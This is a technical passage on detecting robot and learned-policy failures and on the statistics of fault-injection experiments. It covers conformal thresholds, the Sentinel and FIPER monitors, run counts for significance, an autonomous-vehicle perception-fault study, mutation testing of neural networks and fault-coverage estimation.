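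The policy plans several movements at a time. It might plan 16 steps, carry out eight and then plan another 16. The last eight steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. If the policy is working well, the two plans should be compatible.

Comparing one old plan with one new plan isn't enough, since a policy can have several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Sentinel therefore samples many possible plans each time and measures the distance *D* between the old and new sets. It adds up these distances during the run:

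η = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ

*j* is the number of times the policy has replanned. Sentinel raises an alarm if η exceeds a threshold. Agia calls this part STAC, for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency".

STAC can miss a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. In simulated tests where the robots often failed this way, for example by letting go of a cloth before it covered an object, STAC caught only 44 percent of failures. The second part of Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is likely to finish. Together, the two parts caught 93 percent.

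The model needs the whole video. When given only the latest image of the box task, it classified every successful attempt as a failure. It is also slow. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond in the experiments, but a robot that is standing still or drifting off course usually needs less urgent attention than one about to hit something.

The table shows the results for the box task. The thresholds were set using successful runs on familiar boxes. The false alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that a detector flagged as failures.

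| Detector | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, altered boxes | Failures detected, altered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual observations | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Variation between planned actions | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Vision-language model with video | 11% | 5% | 69% |
| Sentinel | 14% | 10% | 100% |

The detector that looks for unusual observations flagged every attempt with an altered box, although the policy succeeded in 41 percent of them. STAC did much better because it responds to how the policy acts in the new situation.

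Sentinel was given no examples of failure beforehand. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts, but ten of each is too few to estimate its error rates precisely.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

STAC's threshold comes from conformal prediction, which sets limits from earlier examples without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful runs and the detector gives each a score. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. Setting the threshold at the highest of the first 19 scores therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

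More generally, with *M* successful runs and an acceptable false alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten runs and a rate of 5 percent, the rank would be 11, which doesn't exist. Even the highest of ten scores gives a false alarm rate of up to 1 in 11, or 9 percent. Sentinel's test with the chair used ten runs and the 95th percentile of their scores, so it could not guarantee 5 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a quantile without the correction for small samples and accordingly calls its false alarm rate approximate.

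The score must summarise a whole run. STAC uses the total score at the end of the run, while *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the highest score during it. The limit then applies to the chance of any false alarm in a run, however often the detector checks. By contrast, the s-bot detector's false alarms could add up over thousands of checks.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal thresholds with a different pair of signs of failure. Its system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations are unusual and the policy's choice of action is uncertain.

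To measure how unusual an observation *O* is, FIPER uses two neural networks. One, *g*, has random weights that never change. The other, *f*, learns to give the same output as *g* on observations from successful runs. Their difference,

*s*(*O*) = ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖,

is small for familiar observations and usually larger for new ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans from the policy and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Two compact groups of plans, one for each side of an obstacle, have low entropy even though the groups are far apart. Plans scattered in every direction have high entropy.

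FIPER adds up each score over a short period and compares the total with a threshold specific to that score. The thresholds change during the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a similar threshold for a single score.

Requiring both signs, as FIPER does, can only reduce false alarms, so if each sign alone has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent, the combination does too. Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its parts does, so false alarms from the two parts can add up. However, FIPER's stricter rule can miss a policy that confidently does the wrong thing. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

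### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but not the number of failures the detector misses, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

It also depends on the new runs being exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, meaning that the order of the runs doesn't affect the probabilities. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that this often isn't true in practice. Measurements close together in time tend to be similar, and the environment, the operator's behaviour, the hardware and the sensors can all change. Using one score per run addresses similarity within a run, but not a camera that slowly drifts over a week of runs.

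In the box task, the guarantee didn't cover altered boxes for either detector. With the same threshold, the detector of unusual observations had a false alarm rate of 2 percent on familiar boxes and 100 percent on altered ones. STAC's rate hardly changed, but only because its score happened to be less sensitive to the alterations.

The choice of successful runs used to set the threshold also matters. Agia tried setting STAC's threshold with the policy's training demonstrations to avoid extra robot runs, but false alarms rose sharply because a policy's small errors lead to situations the demonstrations don't contain. He also removed successful runs in which the robot behaved badly, for example by damaging the box. This makes the detector more sensitive to bad behaviour, but the guarantee then covers only clean successes, so the detector may raise an alarm when the robot succeeds clumsily.

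### When manufactured failures teach the wrong lesson

If manufactured failures differ from successes in some way unrelated to failing, a detector can learn to rely on that difference. Guardian's repeated images may be one such difference. Its altered instructions may be another, because a language model may produce unusual combinations of objects and places. A detector could then learn to flag odd wording without examining the images. Testing it with the images hidden would reveal this, because it would still do better than guessing.

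I-FailSense largely avoids the problem. All its recordings show successful movements, and the wrong instructions are ordinary instructions for similar tasks. Neither the recording nor the instruction alone reveals whether the two match, so the detector has to compare them. The disadvantage is that the training data contain no examples of a robot fumbling.

In FailureGen's industrial experiment, all the labelled moments in the generated clips were failures, so the detector could have learned to associate flaws in generated video with failure. That association wouldn't help on real video, so it can't explain the better test results, but it may have made the improvement smaller. In the second experiment, the researchers also generated videos from the hosts' original movements, so flaws in generated video no longer reliably indicated failure.

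The poor results on real images after training in simulation have a different cause. I-FailSense's simulated successes and failures looked equally artificial, so the detector couldn't use artificial appearance to tell them apart. It failed because real successes looked unlike both. Training on simulated failures and real successes would let a detector use that shortcut, because only the failures would look artificial. The simulated and real data each need to include both successes and failures, as in Guardian's combined training set.

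A conformal threshold based on real successes could also limit the false alarms of a detector trained on manufactured failures. It would not make the detector better at distinguishing successes from failures, so if their scores overlapped heavily, the detector would miss many more failures. But the weakness would at least be visible before anyone used the robot.

The evidence for using manufactured failures is strongest where engineers know what can go wrong, the mistake is easy to see, and the examples resemble the robot's own camera images. FailureGen's dropped reels meet all these conditions. For failures nobody expects, a monitor like Sentinel is a safer choice, although it isn't guaranteed to detect them. Agia notes that such a guarantee would require failed runs as well as successful ones. A guarantee based on manufactured failures would apply only to failures made in the same way.

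## Telling an injected fault's effect from ordinary variation

A failure detector can signal that a robot arm has dropped a cup, but not whether an injected fault caused the drop. A learned policy sometimes fails even when nothing is broken, so a drop after an injection may not be due to the fault. A success doesn't prove the fault harmless either, because the fault may only make drops more likely. The experimenter has to compare failure rates over many runs with and without the fault and decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

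### How many runs it takes

Suppose an arm with a learned policy succeeds in 95 of 100 runs without a fault and in 88 of 100 runs with a blurred camera. If the blur had no effect, the best estimate of the success rate would be the average of the two, 91.5 percent. Two sets of 100 runs at that rate would differ by 7 percentage points or more about 8 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, so this one is not.

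That doesn't make the blur harmless. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of almost 15. The experiment was also too small. If the true success rates are 95 and 88 percent, 100 runs a side have only a 43 percent chance of producing a significant result. This chance is called the power of the experiment, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. The number of runs needed on each side is then roughly

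*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 from the power of 80 percent. With 0.95 and 0.88, *n* is about 245.

At two minutes per run, 245 runs a side would take a real arm 16 hours. Small effects need many more runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a drop from 95 to 94 percent takes more than 8,000 runs a side, or over three weeks of continuous running.

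Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. In the camera experiments on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials without a fault and in none with a broken wrist camera. If the fault had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 90,000 times. But ten trials can miss smaller effects. After ten successes without a fault, the robot has to fail at least five times in ten with the fault before an exact test gives a p-value below 0.05.

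Adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05, for example after getting 0.08 from the first 100, produces too many false findings because each extra look at the data is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. It is safer to fix the number of runs in advance or use a test designed for repeated looks.

The p-value also doesn't measure how much a fault matters. With enough runs, even a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate becomes statistically significant. A study has to report the size of the effect separately, and the choice of measure affects how large it seems. In the example, the success rate falls by 7 percentage points, while the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) rise by a factor of 2.6, from 5/95 to 12/88.

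### Thousands of drives through one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,695 simulated drives without injected faults to 9,661 with the injection software switched on, enough to measure fairly small changes. In each drive, a self-driving car must cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with the right of way approach from the left. The control software picks the nearest gap in the traffic that the car can reach and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of it. A run ends when the car has crossed, collided or stopped permanently.

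The researchers injected faults by changing the list of cars that the control software receives from the perception software. They call the resulting false perceptions hallucinations. This method doesn't depend on what would have caused the mistake, such as a dirty lens or a badly trained network. They left the simulator's ordinary sensor errors on in all the runs, so the car sometimes crashed without an injected fault.

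The paper's statistics correspond to 112 collisions in the baseline runs (1.3 percent) and 375 in the injected runs (3.9 percent), though it doesn't give these rates. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with injection (95 percent confidence interval 2.51 to 3.85). At the baseline rate, the injected runs would have had about 124 collisions, so about a third of the 375 were probably not due to the injections, and nobody can tell which ones.

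The table shows the results for each kind of false perception. The last column compares the average minimum distance to the nearest car with the baseline of 8.62 metres.

| False perception | What the control software receives | Odds ratio for a collision (95% interval) | Change in minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One car is missing | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | All cars in a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide are missing | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | −1.85 m |
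| Angular drift | Cars appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | −1.72 m |
| Phantom perception | A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | −1.60 m |
| Latency | Data arrive about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Every car's distance from the intersection is wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | −1.52 m |

Linear drift was the only fault for which the minimum distance fell sharply but the rise in collisions was not significant. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that their scenario was demanding enough for linear drift to reduce the safety margin but not to cause many more collisions. An average distance of 7.1 metres still leaves plenty of room. The error is also proportional to the distance, so it shrinks as a car gets closer, which probably gives the control software time to correct its plan.

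The number of runs matters at least as much. The published figures correspond to about nine collisions in 480 runs with linear drift, compared with about six at the baseline rate. Even if the true odds ratio is 1.46, detecting it with 80 percent power would take more than 6,000 such runs. The 480 runs are ample for comparing distances, since every run provides one, but far too few for comparing collision rates, since only about one run in 50 ends in a collision. The confidence interval for the odds ratio extends to 2.74, so linear drift could still be as dangerous as the phantom cars.

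### A difference that the faults can't explain

The distance figures have a more serious problem. In half of the injected runs, the simulator decided once, at the start, whether the false perception would be present for the whole run. The probability was 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent, so on average only about 18 percent of these runs should have contained a fault. Yet the average minimum distance across all of these runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline. If the other 82 percent had behaved like baseline runs, the faulty runs would have had to average 9.5 metres below the baseline, which is more than the entire baseline distance of 8.62 metres.

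Something else must therefore have differed between the two batches, unless the software injected faults more often than the paper describes. The reduction in distance was also nearly the same whether the simulator injected a fault with a probability of 1 percent (1.62 metres) or 25 percent (1.52 metres). Linear drift may thus explain little of the reduction.

The evidence that injection increased collisions is better, because it doesn't rely only on comparison with the baseline. Within the injected runs, the collision rate rose from about 0.8 percent at an injection probability of 1 percent to about 10 percent at 50 percent.

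Runs without an active fault also dilute the odds ratios. The runs set up with permanent faults had an odds ratio of 3.86, which corresponds to collisions in 4.8 percent of them. If the runs in this group without an active fault crashed at the baseline rate, the car must have crashed in about 20 percent of the runs with one. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults became active. Without that number, readers don't know the mix of faulty and healthy runs behind an odds ratio, and that mix depends on the experimenter's settings.

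### What a single intersection leaves out

The odds ratios also depend on the layout of the scene. Rotating the perceived cars by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. The odds ratio of 2.52 for angular drift is an average over four rotations to each side. If traffic came from the other direction, rotations to the left might well be the harmful ones instead. Making the first car in the line vanish or appear twice would also have different effects if the gaps were elsewhere.

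The car only had to decide when to cross. It didn't have to follow another vehicle, change lanes or avoid a pedestrian. Linear drift might be much more dangerous on a motorway, where a car continually relies on the distance to the vehicle ahead. The control software was deliberately simple, and the perception data came from the simulator's record of the scene, with some error added, rather than from a real perception system.

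A car that stops permanently also counts as safe by both of the study's measures. A phantom car could make the control software wait indefinitely for a gap, which would fail the passengers without causing a crash. Nascimento and colleagues propose measuring unsuccessful crossings in future work. They also say their numerical results apply only to this scenario and implementation, so the ranking of the six false perceptions is not a general guide to which ones a car most needs protection from.

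### Pairing runs by random seed

A simulator allows a fairer comparison than separate batches of runs with and without the fault. Random numbers determine the starting positions, the sensor noise and often the policy's choice among possible movements. A formula generates these numbers from a value called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. The experimenter can therefore run each seed twice, once with the fault and once without, so that an awkwardly placed cup, for example, starts in the same place in both runs.

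Suppose the 100 runs with the blurred camera and the 100 without it had been paired in this way. Both runs succeeded in 87 pairs and both failed in four. Only the fault-free run succeeded in eight pairs, and only the blurred run in one. The totals are still 95 successes without the blur and 88 with it. The 91 pairs with matching outcomes don't help show which condition is better, so the test uses only the other nine. If the blur had no effect, each of the nine would be equally likely to favor either condition, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would be 20/512, or about 0.04, so the same number of runs now gives a significant result.

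The gain from pairing depends on how much the shared conditions determine the outcome. If most ordinary failures come from awkward starting positions, the two runs of a pair will usually fail together, and pairing helps a lot. Pairing helps less if failures depend on small timing differences that the seed doesn't control. Nvidia's driving software, for example, never runs exactly the same way twice.

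The two runs in a pair also diverge once the fault has changed an action. The program may then use the next random number for a different purpose in each run, so that even the weather or the other cars differ. Giving each source of randomness its own seed prevents much of this. On a real robot, the experimenter can return objects to marked positions and alternate between runs with and without the fault, so that a warming motor or fading daylight affects both conditions equally.

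Pairing each injected run in the driving study with a fault-free run under the same conditions would have made the unexplained difference in distance much less likely. If the fault never became active, the two runs should have ended with nearly identical distances, so an unintended change between the batches would have been obvious. Nascimento and colleagues didn't save the seeds of their runs, so the cause is now hard to find.

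### False findings when there are many faults

Fault injection campaigns usually test more than one fault. If an experimenter tests 20 harmless faults and calls a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A list of "critical" faults from such a campaign may include some that have no effect.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 faults, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5 percent, but it requires more runs. In the blurred-camera example, reaching 80 percent power takes about 467 runs a side instead of 245.

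The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of findings that are false. The experimenter ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and counts all results up to that rank as findings. This suits an early search for weaknesses, where one false lead among 20 does little harm. The stricter method makes more sense if each finding leads to an expensive redesign.

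In the driving study, Nascimento and colleagues compared 17 specific settings with the baseline at a threshold of 0.05 and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Ten were significant, and nine of these had p-values below 0.001, so they remain significant under either the Bonferroni or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The tenth was surprising, because hiding the third car or adding a phantom in its place reduced the odds of a collision to 0.24 times the baseline. Its p-value of 0.014 fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.003 (0.05/17) but passes the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.029 at rank ten. The result rests on about three collisions, where the baseline rate would have given 12. It could be real, since false information about a car may make the control software choose a safer gap, but it needs confirmation.

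The best way to confirm a fault's effect is to repeat the fault in a new set of runs. The faults that look worst in a large campaign look that way partly by chance, so their measured effects tend to be too large. An experimenter can screen all the faults with a moderate number of runs, then repeat only the most harmful ones with new seeds and take the effect sizes from the second set. The same caution applies to a search like DriveFI's, which selects faults predicted to be dangerous.

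### When retraining looks like a fault

Mutation testing plants faults to find out whether a set of tests would detect them, whereas all the experiments above plant faults to learn what they do to a system. In ordinary software, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test "kills" a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. The share of mutants killed, called the mutation score, estimates how well the tests find real mistakes.

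*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted this method to neural networks. Eight of its mutation operators, the rules for planting faults, change the training data or training program, for example by mislabelling some images or removing a layer. The network must then be retrained. Another eight change the trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights.

Ma and colleagues say that a test set kills a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one input that the original network classified correctly. A large test set nearly always contains such an input, so the usual mutation score would be close to 100 percent for almost any test set. They therefore count killed classes instead. With images of the ten digits, a mutant that misclassifies some sevens and some nines has two of its ten classes killed. The mutation score is the average share of killed classes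 over all mutants. In their experiments on two collections of small images, test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes always scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class, as they should under a sensible measure.

But the definition also counts differences that the injected fault did not cause. Training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order, so two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes. One of DeepMutation's operators only shuffles the training data. If a test set "kills" such a mutant, the reason may only be that the network was trained again.

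Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, compared two groups of networks instead of two single networks. The tester trains the original network and the mutant several times each, then applies a statistical test to their accuracies. With Humbatova, they built this test into a tool, *DeepCrime* (2021). They defined 35 mutation operators based on three studies of real faults in deep learning systems and implemented 24 of them. The tool trains 20 networks of each kind and counts the mutant as killed if the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect size, Cohen's *d*, is at least 0.5. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation of the accuracies.

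The second condition is meant to exclude trivial differences, but with 20 networks on each side it excludes almost nothing that the p-value test doesn't already exclude. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 20, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if *d* is at least about 0.64. The condition starts to exclude more results only with more than about 32 networks on each side. Because *d* is measured in standard deviations, a difference that meets the condition can also be tiny in practice. One network used in DeepCrime recognises handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 99.15 percent and a standard deviation of 0.06 points, so a *d* of 0.64 amounts to about four more mistakes in 10,000 images.

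### From a verdict to a probability

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) checked whether DeepCrime would give the same result if someone else trained the networks. They trained the digit network 200 times on all the data and 200 times with each of five shares of the data removed. They then repeatedly drew 20 unaltered networks and 20 others and applied DeepCrime's rule. The table shows how often it reported a mutation.

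| Training data removed | Comparisons that reported a mutation |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Two testers using the same mutant and test images would therefore often disagree. With the networks trained for DeepCrime, the rule reported a mutation when 9.29 percent of the data was missing but not when 12.38 percent was.

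Tambon and colleagues treat this as a defect of the rule, especially the 6 percent of cases in which it reported a mutation in unaltered networks. But any test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive about 5 percent of the time. The other percentages are the power of a comparison with 20 networks on each side, and more networks would raise them. The mistake is to treat the result of one comparison as a fixed property of the mutant.

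Tambon and colleagues instead estimate the probability π that the rule reports a mutation. If all values of π are treated as equally likely beforehand, and the rule reports a mutation in *k* of *N* repeated comparisons, the updated distribution for π is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *N* − *k*). With 45 reports in 100 comparisons, its mean is 46/102, or about 0.45. To allow for the limited number of trained networks, they repeat the calculation on 100 random resamplings of them and average the results.

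They then measure whether the distribution is closer to that of a mutant the rule always reports or to that of one it never reports. They suggest counting a mutant as killed only if the distribution is clearly closer to the first. By this standard, the tests kill only the mutant with 30.93 percent of the data missing. The method is more stable but needs about 200 trained networks of each kind instead of 20. π also still depends on the size of the groups being compared, so the same mutant would have a higher π with 50 networks in each group than with 20.

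Later work applies the idea to individual test inputs. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) defines the killing probability of a test input *t* as

*KP*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *KI*ᵢ(*t*)

where *n* is the number of times the altered network has been trained, and *KI*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if the input exposes the *i*-th of these networks and 0 otherwise. An image that exposes seven out of ten has a killing probability of 0.7. This is more useful to a tester than a single verdict on the whole test set, because it identifies the inputs that detect a fault reliably.

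Killing probabilities can also measure how well a mutant represents a real fault. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) calls a mutant realistic if tests detect it about as easily as the real fault it imitates, and compares the two input by input. If an image exposes a real mistake in the training program 70 percent of the time but the corresponding mutant only 10 percent of the time, the mutant is a poor substitute, at least for that image. The same comparison would work for robots, with a task replacing the image and a worn joint replacing the programming mistake.

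Retraining takes a lot of computation, so altering finished networks is an attractive alternative. *MuFF* (2025), a tool that does this, is subject to a second source of chance because its operators often change a randomly selected layer or randomly selected data. An unlucky selection can make a damaging kind of fault look harmless. Experimenters who flip random bits in a drone's software face the same problem. In both cases, the remedy is to sample many locations before judging the kind of fault.

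### Learned controllers

Mutation testing came late to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that many robot controllers use. In *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Zhang, Harman and colleagues surveyed 144 papers on testing machine learning and found only one that tested reinforcement learning. Telling a fault's effect from ordinary variation is at least as hard there. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) points out that a test may distinguish a mutated agent from a healthy one when both are trained with one random seed, but not with another.

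The 2023 paper also notes that earlier work on other kinds of network excluded mutants for which the statistical test had less than 80 percent power. This avoids unreliable verdicts, but it tends to remove the subtle faults, so a test set may look better than it is. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) concentrate on making the faults realistic. They searched software repositories for real mistakes by developers in reinforcement learning programs, sorted them into a taxonomy and derived their mutation operators from it.

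Variation between trainings also affects how to interpret fault injection in learned robot policies. Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 and GR00T 450 times with each camera fault, which is plenty to measure how a particular trained network responds. But they trained only one version of each model with measurements of the robot's own position and one without. Extra runs can't show how much of the difference between those versions comes from the measurements and how much from chance in training. In both models, the version with the measurements did better with a black image, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Separating the two effects would require training each version several times and comparing the trained networks rather than individual runs.

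## From injected faults to a claim about reliability

A large enough experiment can show that a blurred camera makes a robot arm drop more cups, but not how many cups the arm will drop in a customer's kitchen, because the experimenter decided how often to blur the camera. To claim that the arm is reliable, an engineer also has to know how often each fault occurs in use and how likely the arm's detector is to catch it.

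### Coverage is a weighted average

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a fault occurring in use is of kind *i*, and *c*ᵢ the probability that the detector catches a fault of that kind. The detector's overall coverage is

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢ *c*ᵢ

where the *p*ᵢ add up to 1. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of stuck parts but only 40 percent of slow drifts, such as a distance sensor whose readings creep upwards over several weeks. If 90 percent of the injected faults are stuck parts and 10 percent are drifts, the detector scores 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 40 = 93.1 percent. If only 30 percent of the faults in use are stuck parts and 70 percent are drifts, its coverage is 57.7 percent. It misses six times as large a share of the faults as the test suggested, although nothing about the detector has changed.

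Errors of this kind will often make the detector look better than it is, because a stuck part is much easier to inject than a realistic drift. The swarm and joint-fault experiments gave every fault type the same number of runs, so their averages don't necessarily reflect performance in use.

If an experimenter reports each *c*ᵢ separately, readers can calculate the coverage for their own mix of faults. In the example, that coverage must lie between 40 and 99 percent, unless the robot has a kind of fault that isn't on the list. Most of the incidents in *Learning from Fleet Experience* began with computing or network faults, which a list of stuck motors and wrong joint angles doesn't include.

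For some faults, engineers know the rates quite well. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) uses three large studies of memory chips, which found 0.044 to 0.066 transient errors per megabit in a billion hours. At the average rate, a flipped bit would hit a program that runs for one second and uses a megabyte of memory about once in 7.5 trillion runs. The surveys of mobile robots are much rougher, with averages from 6 to 24 hours between failures.

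### How many trials a coverage figure needs

If the experimenter draws faults at random from the mix that occurs in use, the share the detector catches is a fair estimate of *C*, but with few trials it can be far off. Suppose a detector catches all 20 faults in a test, as the s-bot detector did in the follow-the-leader task. A detector that misses 13.9 percent of faults would also catch 20 in a row about one time in 20, since 0.861²⁰ is about 0.05. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect score on 20 faults rules out only miss rates above about 14 percent.

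A run of *n* detections without a miss gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for the miss rate. Showing that coverage is at least 99 percent takes 299 detections in a row. Showing 99.9 percent takes 2,995, or about 100 hours of trials at two minutes each. *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* (Smith, Johnson and colleagues, 1997) calls estimating coverage for extremely dependable systems "a daunting task".

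With random draws, most trials go to common faults, even if the detector handles those almost perfectly. Stratified sampling spends the trials better. The experimenter divides the faults into groups, called strata, tests each group separately and combines the results:

*Ĉ* = Σ *p*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

Here, *d*ᵢ is the number of faults detected in *n*ᵢ trials with group *i*. In the example with 90 percent stuck parts, 100 random draws give a coverage estimate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Testing 65 stuck parts and 35 drifts instead reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, which would take about 335 random draws. If better field data arrive later, the experimenter can change the weights without repeating any trials.

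The difficult part is setting limits that reflect how uncertain the estimate is. Powell, Cukier and Arlat first used a normal approximation, which treats the estimate as following a bell curve. In *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (1996), they then examined whether this is valid for systems with high coverage. For example, if the detector catches 20 faults out of 20, the simplest version of the approximation gives a standard error of zero, as though the coverage were certain to be 100 percent.

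They replaced the approximation with confidence regions. A region contains every combination of the *c*ᵢ that is reasonably compatible with the results, and the lowest overall coverage in it serves as a lower limit. They compared three ways to define the region and found that only one was practical to compute, though it was often more conservative than the other two.

This caution can greatly raise the upper limit on the miss rate. A simple way to build a region is to set a limit for each kind of fault, high enough that all the limits hold together with 95 percent confidence. With ten kinds of fault and 20 detections in 20 trials of each, every limit is 23 percent, and so is the overall limit. If the 200 detections had come from faults drawn at random from the real mix, the overall limit would be 1.5 percent. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified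 fault-injection*, also tried Bayesian methods, which start with a probability distribution for the coverage and update it with the results.

### From coverage to a failure rate

If faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, a detector with coverage *C* misses λ(1 − *C*) faults per hour. For a robot with one fault every 8 hours, coverage of 93.1 percent means one missed fault every 116 hours, and coverage of 57.7 percent means one every 19 hours.

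Arlat and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation for Delta-4, a European design for networks of computers that keep working when one of them fails. They forced wrong voltages onto the pins of 86 chips in one of four networked computers and checked whether the other three could keep working. In the final version, 4,019 of the injected faults caused an error, and the network failed to tolerate 18 of them, a coverage of 99.55 percent, with 95 percent confidence limits of 99.34 and 99.70.

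The researchers then combined the coverage with the rates at which computers break down and get repaired, and estimated that the network would run 500 to 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure. The range comes from two assumptions about what happens when a fault also knocks healthy computers off the network. Allowing for the limited number of trials widened the range to between 400 and 4,000 times. The highest estimate of reliability was thus ten times the lowest, even with 4,000 trials and a very narrow confidence interval for the coverage.

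Detection time also matters. *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* (Arlat and Crouzet, 1996) points out that dependability is particularly sensitive to both the final coverage and how long detection takes. If a detector eventually catches 99 percent of stuck steering motors, but only 80 percent before the robot reaches the wall, the formula should use 80 percent.

Coverage is also a poor way to compare two systems, because it leaves out how many faults occur in each. Suppose 10 percent of random bit flips in a program's memory cause a failure. If a programmer doubles the memory by adding data the program never uses, only 5 percent of flips will cause a failure, so coverage rises from 90 to 95 percent. But the larger memory also has twice as many flips, so the program fails as often as before. Schirmeier and colleagues want researchers to compare programs by the estimated total number of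 failures instead. Coverage could mislead in the same way if an engineer gave a robot a second computer to check the first, since the second computer can break too.

### The same fault with different inputs

The *c*ᵢ are not fixed properties of the detector either, since they can change with the program's input. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson flipped bits in a processor designed for spacecraft while it sorted seven numbers. They tested 25 starting orders, injecting 4,000 faults for each. With one order, 7.80 percent of the faults led to a wrong result that no mechanism detected. When the numbers started in reverse order, 13.67 percent did. The program and the fault model were identical, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

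The starting order determines how often the processor runs each part of the program and which data it uses, and the error checks protect some parts better than others. Folkesson and Karlsson therefore treat coverage as a weighted sum over inputs, with each input weighted by its probability in use. To avoid testing every input, they predicted the coverage for one input from the results for another. They could distinguish inputs with high, medium and low coverage this way, but the predictions were not very accurate.

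*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that measuring coverage in each situation and averaging the results, weighted by how often each situation occurs, can give the wrong answer. The paper studies systems in which one component does the work and another, the checker, looks for its mistakes.

Suppose a robot does half its tasks in tidy rooms and half in cluttered ones. In tidy rooms, it fails 1 percent of the time and the checker catches 90 percent of the failures. In cluttered rooms, it fails 9 percent of the time and the checker catches 50 percent. The two coverage rates average 70 percent, but the checker catches only 54 percent of all failures because nine out of ten happen in cluttered rooms. If the checker did best where the robot failed most, the average would instead be too low, so it is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the true coverage.

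Popov and Strigini conclude that a new mix of faults or inputs could in principle move the coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but an engineer who applies a laboratory coverage figure to a new setting still needs an argument that it holds there. That argument is good when injection only speeds up faults that would happen anyway. If researchers expose a computer to stronger radiation than it would meet in use, with the same mix of particles hitting the same places, the share of faults it catches should hardly change, as long as it can handle each fault before the next arrives.

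### Planted bugs and real bugs

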